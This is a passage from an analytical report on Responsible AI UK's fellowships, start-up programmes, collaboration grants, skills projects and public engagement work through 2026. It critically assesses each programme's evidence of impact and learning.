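The idea of impact had changed. Impact projects had been expected to share their work openly, whereas fellows had to show that they had "protectable IP", ideas or inventions they could stop competitors from copying. The panel judged market demand, the business plan and expected benefits to the UK economy. Potential benefits to society were one item in a long list. The annual report names responsible AI as one of five things the panel assessed. The call's scoring criteria had no such heading, but applicants did have to complete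 a section on responsible innovation.

RAi UK chose three fellows and said the awards totalled "over £300,000". Three fellowships at the maximum would cost RAi UK exactly £300,000, so the figure probably includes part of the universities' share. Zoe Kourtzi at Cambridge is developing a tool to predict dementia early. Lars Kunze at the University of the West of England is building software that analyses data from "black box" recorders in robots and other autonomous systems, to explain accidents and warn of new ones. David Elizondo at De Montfort University uses AI to spot damaged bananas and cut waste.

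Only Kunze's product is mainly meant to make AI itself safer or more accountable. The banana system uses AI for a good purpose, which is a looser meaning of "responsible AI" that could cover almost any useful product.

RAi UK has also tried to find founders at an earlier stage. IGNITION, a three-week online hackathon in 2025, invited researchers to form teams and develop start-up ideas. RAi UK's *Responsible AI IGNITION Startup Hackathon Wraps with Bold AI Solutions* reports 135 participants and eight finalists, who pitched in London on 12 June. The winner, Epiblink, proposed an AI system to help people manage photosensitive epilepsy.

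A two-day bootcamp followed in September, where researchers competed for places on AIR26, a six-month programme to prepare start-ups for investors. The annual report includes a diagram of the numbers expected at each stage. They appear to be targets, since they include a demo day that had not yet taken place:

| Stage | Apparent target | Reported for the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in hackathons | 300 | 135 |
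| Researchers in bootcamps | 50 | Not given |
| Start-ups in the six-month programme | 30 | Not given |
| Start-ups at the demo day | 15 | 5 |
| Start-ups launched and funded | 7 | Not given |

The diagram gives no dates for its targets. If they were for a single year, AIR26 fell well short, with five of the planned 15 teams at its demo day on 4 March 2026. If they cover the programme until RAi UK's funding ends in March 2028, there is time for two more rounds, and five teams a year would bring the total to 15. RAi UK's *Artificial Intelligence Responsibly (AIR) Programme* names the five teams and invites interest in AIR27, but reports no investment in the teams. DefChat, which aims to enforce people's consent when AI uses their voices, deals directly with a harm that AI causes. Others use AI to find defects in computer chips, design floating wind platforms or detect infections in animals.

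### Short collaborations and the calls of September 2026

The Collaboration Grants moved back towards research. RAi UK normally capped each grant at £20,000, mostly for travel and living costs, and judged applications mainly on the quality of the research and what the collaboration would add to it. The 11 awards average about £18,000.

The projects had little money and even less time. RAi UK planned to notify applicants in mid-December 2025, and it announced the awards on 26 January 2026, nine weeks before the 31 March deadline for finishing every project. Sascha Ott at Warwick was to work with two NHS trusts to evaluate software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Miriam Fernandez at the Open University was to examine how AI affects the gender pay gap. A few months is enough to agree on methods and perhaps run a small trial, but not to find out whether hospital staff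 save time over a year or whether women's pay changes.

The call corrected one weakness of the 2023 impact call. It expected any team proposing a new toolkit or framework to include a likely user as a partner and to evaluate how well it worked in use. That requirement would have been more valuable in the impact call, where the average grant was more than ten times as large and projects had up to 18 months to meet it.

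In September 2026 RAi UK opened two calls that continue both lines of work. Venture Top Ups, which appears from its name to offer extra money to existing ventures, ran from 23 September to 14 October. Trustworthy Evaluation of AI Tools in Science and Engineering opened on 30 September and gave teams two weeks to register. It fits one of RAi UK's priorities for 2026, which was to work with measurement specialists on better ways to assess AI systems, so that organisations know more about what they are buying.

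## Skills, training and public engagement

Better information about an AI tool helps an organisation only if its staff can interpret the information and are willing to act on it. RAi UK set up the skills grants to teach this kind of judgement, mainly to people outside the technology industry. It also ran events and networks, some to teach people about AI and others to gather their opinions.

### What responsible AI skills are

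A UK government briefing divides AI skills into technical, non-technical, and responsible or ethical skills. People need technical skills to build, adapt and maintain AI systems. General AI literacy is a basic understanding of what AI is, what it can do and how to get useful results from it. Responsible AI skills help people decide whether to use a system, work out who it could harm, and make sure somebody checks it.

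Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads chest X-rays. An engineer needs technical skills to connect it to the hospital's records. A nurse with general AI literacy knows that the software learned from earlier X-rays and can make mistakes. Someone with responsible AI skills would ask whether those X-rays came from patients like the hospital's own, who will check the results, and how patients could challenge them. A patient representative who can't code may have these skills even if the engineer doesn't.

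RAi UK (2024) described these skills in its call for the skills grants but did not define them. It wanted people to learn the critical thinking needed for the "deployment and oversight" of AI, covering safety, security, misuse and environmental damage. The UK government's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* is narrower. Its two responsible skills are understanding the risks of using AI and analysing information with AI tools, which includes checking outputs and spotting errors. Neither requires a worker to consider whether the employer should have bought the tool.

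In *Open Letter to the UK Government*, Davies (2025) objected to a similar emphasis on technical and practical skills in a drive for students and workers that the prime minister had announced that June. Davies asked for "critical AI literacy" for all citizens, which is close to what RAi UK means by responsible AI skills. But demand for this may be weak. In research for the UK government, people tended to think of AI skills as the ability to get the output they wanted, and someone who already gets good answers from a chatbot may not see any need for a course.

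### The review of existing training

RAi UK reviewed the training already available. The search for materials ran from March to July 2024, but applications for the skills grants closed in June, so the full results came too late to shape the call.

Klyshbekova, Reyes Cruz and colleagues describe the review in *A UK perspective on responsible education for responsible AI*. The 21 reviewers included academics from 13 UK universities and three people from civil society. They began with four resources: a Microsoft course on its own AI principles, a guide from the software company Dataiku, training from the Alan Turing Institute on AI in medical settings, and university teaching materials on race and gender in generative AI. Over five workshops, they discussed the faults in these resources and developed questions for judging others.

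Meanwhile, two researchers searched Google using 17 variations of "responsible", 21 of "artificial intelligence" and 13 of "training". RAi UK's first annual report gives the number of resources found as 250, but the final total was 280. After removing duplicates, dead links and irrelevant or non-UK material, the researchers had 211. About half of these cost money, and a third were university degrees. The reviewers set aside degrees and paid courses and assessed 47 free resources, the kind that a working person with a spare afternoon might find. The results were poor:

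| Quality | Resources that had it |
|---|---|
| A stated audience | 70% |
| Stated learning outcomes | 34% |
| Clear engagement with a particular context | 28% |
| An explicit definition of responsible AI | 17% |
| A high level of active, learner-centred teaching | 1 of 47 |

According to RAi UK, some courses used "responsible AI" as a keyword but taught only technical topics. Others listed principles such as fairness without explaining how to apply them in a particular job. The reviewers judged that 43% of the resources served a private interest, and for 23% they couldn't tell who the makers were or what their qualifications were. One reviewer was unsure whether the Microsoft course was training or a sales pitch. Abbott, Aicardi and colleagues point out in *Four things to look for when choosing your next Responsible AI training* that a company that has invested heavily in large language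 models may avoid teaching people when not to use one.

These figures cover free online training in mid-2024, not degrees. The reviewers divided the 47 resources among themselves, so some ratings may reflect one person's opinion. Most reviewers also worked at universities, which compete with companies to teach this subject. This could bias their ratings of whether a course serves a private interest more than their ratings of whether it states its learning outcomes, which anyone can check.

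### Four markers of a good resource

RAi UK condensed the findings into four markers of a good resource, which its 2025 annual report explains. The resource fits its context and covers an AI system's whole life, from design to use. Its developers are qualified and treat the subject in a balanced way. It has a clear audience and offers several ways to learn. Finally, it encourages learners to reflect on AI's effects on society and discuss them.

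The wording has varied between versions. RAi UK's *Landscape Analysis of Responsible AI Educational Resources* includes a marker for defining responsible AI in both social and technical terms. The published article has five points, including one about questioning the provider's interests. The annual report's version drops the marker on definitions, even though 83% of the resources lacked a definition, and replaces the point about interests with one about trust and qualifications. The new point is a weaker test, because Microsoft has plenty of qualified staff and the reviewers worried mainly about what the company stood to gain.

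The markers are not an official standard. *Four Markers of Effective Responsible AI Skills Resources*, a King's College London webinar notice, describes them as "initial" and lists national quality benchmarks as a topic for discussion.

### The 2024 call and its six projects

RAi UK's £500,000 skills call funded projects lasting six to 12 months. Teams had to produce open educational resources, which could be anything from lesson plans to apps, for groups such as AI developers, managers, teachers or the public. Each project had to serve at least one of four aims: developing national skills frameworks, retraining people within or across industries (including schools), raising public awareness, and using education to reduce disadvantage. RAi UK hoped to fund at least one project for each aim.

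The panel gave most weight to the quality of the proposal, including how the team would create and deliver its materials. It also looked for a partner outside academia who had helped design the project. No criterion covered how a team would assess whether people had learned from its work, although the grant conditions mentioned monitoring and evaluation in general terms.

| Project | Lead | Main audience |
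|---|---|---|
| AI, Law and Legal Training | Francine Ryan, Open University | Lawyers, advisers and the public |
| AI in Secondary Schools | Judy Robertson, Edinburgh | Teachers |
| Generative AI Skills in Schools | Konstantina Martzoukou, Robert Gordon | Pupils and school librarians |
| Ways of (Machine) Seeing | Geoff Cox, London South Bank | Art and design teachers |
| Misinformation/Disinformation and Generative AI | Reem Talhouk, Northumbria | Young refugees and asylum seekers |
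| Exploring AI: From Picture Books to Epic Games | Oli Buckley, Loughborough | Children and adults |

Four of the six projects are mainly about schools. Ramchurn told the University of Southampton that RAi UK's work with researchers had revealed clear gaps there, and the training review found few resources for school teachers or health professionals. However, none of the six projects was designed for health professionals, and none focused on AI developers, the first group named in the call. The closest thing to a national skills framework was a draft curriculum in the Edinburgh project.

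### The Open University's law courses

Chatbots can invent court cases or get the law wrong, which is dangerous for lawyers and more so for people who can't afford one. Ryan's team held three online workshops with people from the legal, advice and education sectors, then wrote eight free courses in response to their concerns. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and other problems, worked on the courses with the commercial law firms Fieldfisher, Mishcon de Reya and Browne Jacobson.

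The courses do fairly well on the four markers:

| Marker | How the courses measure up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fits its context | They cover ethical use, risk and regulation in legal work, but seem to concentrate on using AI rather than designing it | Mostly met |
| Trusted developers | A university wrote them with an advice charity; the law firms have commercial interests, but don't mainly sell AI | Met |
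| Clear audience | The audience ranges from law firms to people representing themselves, but they can choose among eight courses | Mostly met |
| Encourages discussion | The team planned case studies and interactive materials, but people can take an online course alone | Unclear |

On this evidence, the courses are better than most of the 47 free resources in the review. But the four markers cover only the material and its makers, so a course could meet all of them and still teach people very little.

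RAi UK reports more than 56,000 course views, an average of about 7,000 per course, and says this demonstrates "urgent demand". The figure suggests that many people were interested, but views are weak evidence of uptake. Completion figures would be more informative, particularly for Citizens Advice staff, whose mistakes could affect many clients. The team has also talked to the Bar and the Law Society about promoting the courses to their members. If either made the courses part of its regular professional training, that would be much stronger evidence of uptake.

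### Edinburgh's work with teachers

Robertson's team recruited six "AI in Residence" teachers to help write classroom materials. Together they covered five subjects and made extra resources for pupils with additional support needs. The team also trained about 200 teachers, some of whom tried the materials in class and sent comments that the team used to improve the materials. A website lets teachers review AI tools and lessons for one another.

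In August 2025 the team posted its *Teach AI Literacy Handbook* to every secondary school in Scotland. The handbook contains the draft AI curriculum, which the Scottish Government, Education Scotland and the Scottish Qualifications Authority supported. If the curriculum became official, it could matter more than the handbook, because it would also reach pupils whose teachers had not read the handbook.

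Posting a handbook to every school distributes it widely, but staff may not read it. Attendance at a training session is better evidence of engagement, because teachers have at least given up some time. Neither shows that pupils became better at recognising a biased or false answer.

### Did anyone measure learning?

RAi UK reports no before-and-after test of learners for any of the six projects. RAi UK's *Skills Projects* refers to "meaningful learning gains" but gives no measurements. The Northumbria team planned to evaluate its materials, and RAi UK says the project improved participants' AI and media literacy but gives no scores. The impact project SAGE-RAI did run a comparison with real learners.

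Both projects could have run a useful test at little cost. The Open University could have shown advisers ten chatbot answers, some containing invented cases, before the course and again three months later. In Scotland, the team sent all the handbooks at once, which left no school for comparison. It could have posted half in August and the rest in January, then compared pupils at the two groups of schools in December. A project of 12 months or less leaves little time for this, especially when the team spends most of it writing the materials.

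### The other four projects

In **Generative AI Skills in Schools**, pupils helped create cartoons about using AI responsibly, and the team wrote a toolkit for school librarians on academic honesty and checking information. The project won a "university-wide" award for public engagement, apparently from its own university, though RAi UK calls the award external validation.

**Ways of (Machine) Seeing** worked with art and design teachers on activities for exploring computer vision and generative art without specialist software. The activities also raise questions about authorship and bias.

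Talhouk's project set up a computer club where young refugees and asylum seekers helped design lessons on AI and misinformation. The Guardian Foundation is interested in using the materials in NewsWise, its programme for schoolchildren.

*Improving AI skills in schools and communities*, by Abaci, Robertson and colleagues, describes the two parts of **Exploring AI**: an A-to-Z picture book for primary school children and a "megagame", a large role-playing game in which older children and adults work through AI dilemmas.

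### Teaching the public, consulting it and giving it a say

"Public engagement" can mean teaching people, consulting them or giving them a say. Teaching gives people information, while consulting asks for their views but leaves the decision to somebody else. People have a say only when they control part of the decision, such as what a project studies or how it spends its money. For example, a council teaches residents when it explains its new benefits software and consults them when it surveys them about it. Residents have a say if a panel of them can stop the council from buying the software.

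The 2023 town halls, along with 22 roundtables, helped RAi UK choose three themes for its keystone call: organisations and the economy, harms and benefits, and law and regulation. RAi UK describes the town halls as open, but the people it lists at the roundtables came from universities, companies, charities and government, so it mostly consulted professionals.

The AI Fringe, which RAi UK co-founded, was a series of events alongside the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* describes the discussion as "deliberately open to the public" and welcomes a later government document's coverage of some of the same issues. Participants had no control over what ministers did next, and the government could easily have picked up these issues elsewhere, since bias and data protection were already familiar concerns.

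**AI Champions** is mostly a teaching network, which RAi UK launched in June 2024 for people working in health and social care. It partly makes up for the lack of a skills grant in that field. It had more than 60 members by late 2025. RAi UK's *AI Champions* now puts the number at more than 150, and the long-term goal is to have a champion in every NHS trust.

Champions can train colleagues, check that AI use follows ethical standards, work with patients and help write local policy. They are also supposed to promote AI's potential, which could make it awkward for them to tell a hospital that its new system isn't good enough. Nitin Shrotri, the retired surgeon who coordinates the network, wanted it to give doctors support from their peers. He reports that complaints about doctors' use of AI have started to reach their regulator. The network may give clinicians more influence over AI in their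 hospitals, but patients depend on the Champions to pass on their concerns. Membership figures don't show how often a Champion has changed a purchase or stopped AI from being used unsafely.

Public Voices in AI, a satellite project with its own UKRI funding, came closest to giving people a say. Helen Kennedy and Ros Williams at the University of Sheffield led it. Much of the work was research on consultation. The team reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes and surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers about how they take account of the public's views. It also ran trials in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth, where community researchers studied the views of minorities and other excluded groups.

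The project passed up to £195,000, about a fifth of its £1 million budget, to four smaller projects that underrepresented communities led or collaborated on. Recipients included the Workers' Observatory and the Migrants' Rights Network. A panel of members of the public also helped guide the main project. The communities and panel members had some control over the research, but not over the AI systems being studied. For example, delivery riders might use a grant to show that an app sets their pay unfairly, but the company would still decide whether to change it.

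### What 2026 added

Through the AI+Us Alliance, RAi UK is trying to take its skills materials around the country. According to RAi UK's *AI+Us Alliance*, the alliance is for schools, teachers and policymakers, and runs roadshows in schools and community halls. Its first three events of 2026, however, were at universities. The Nottingham event in January was free and open to families, but most people at the Glasgow event in February were university students, and the Southampton event in March brought together students from across the university. These students probably already had easier access to AI training than most of the people the alliance wants to reach.

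The content varied too. RAi UK's *AI+Us Alliance 2026* advertised games in Nottingham and a chance to ask "big questions" about AI's effects. In Southampton, RAi UK invited people to use AI on local problems such as carbon emissions. This exercise teaches responsible AI skills only if participants also consider whether AI suits the problem.

A campaign that grew out of Public Voices in AI has gone further to reach the public. University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches* describes the campaign's online comics about AI in everyday life, which it also promotes at bus stops and on the radio. Susan Oman's team first held workshops in Plymouth, Sheffield and the Morecambe Bay area, where people helped decide what the campaign would teach and how. They wanted characters and stories rather than webinars or reports. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the campaign through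 a separate award, so it follows from RAi UK's work but is not one of its grants.

RAi UK also planned to pilot responsible adoption of AI in 2026 in an NHS integrated care system, a partnership that plans health and social care for an area. On 24 April it held a meeting on AI in the NHS with King's Health Partners and the Policy Institute at King's College London. RAi UK's *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS* (2026) reports that 50 people from the NHS, government, research, industry and community organisations worked together on an action plan. In May, King's Health Partners (2026) named a south-east London care body among the partners of RAi UK's health group. That body would be a natural place for the pilot, but it is unclear whether the pilot has begun.
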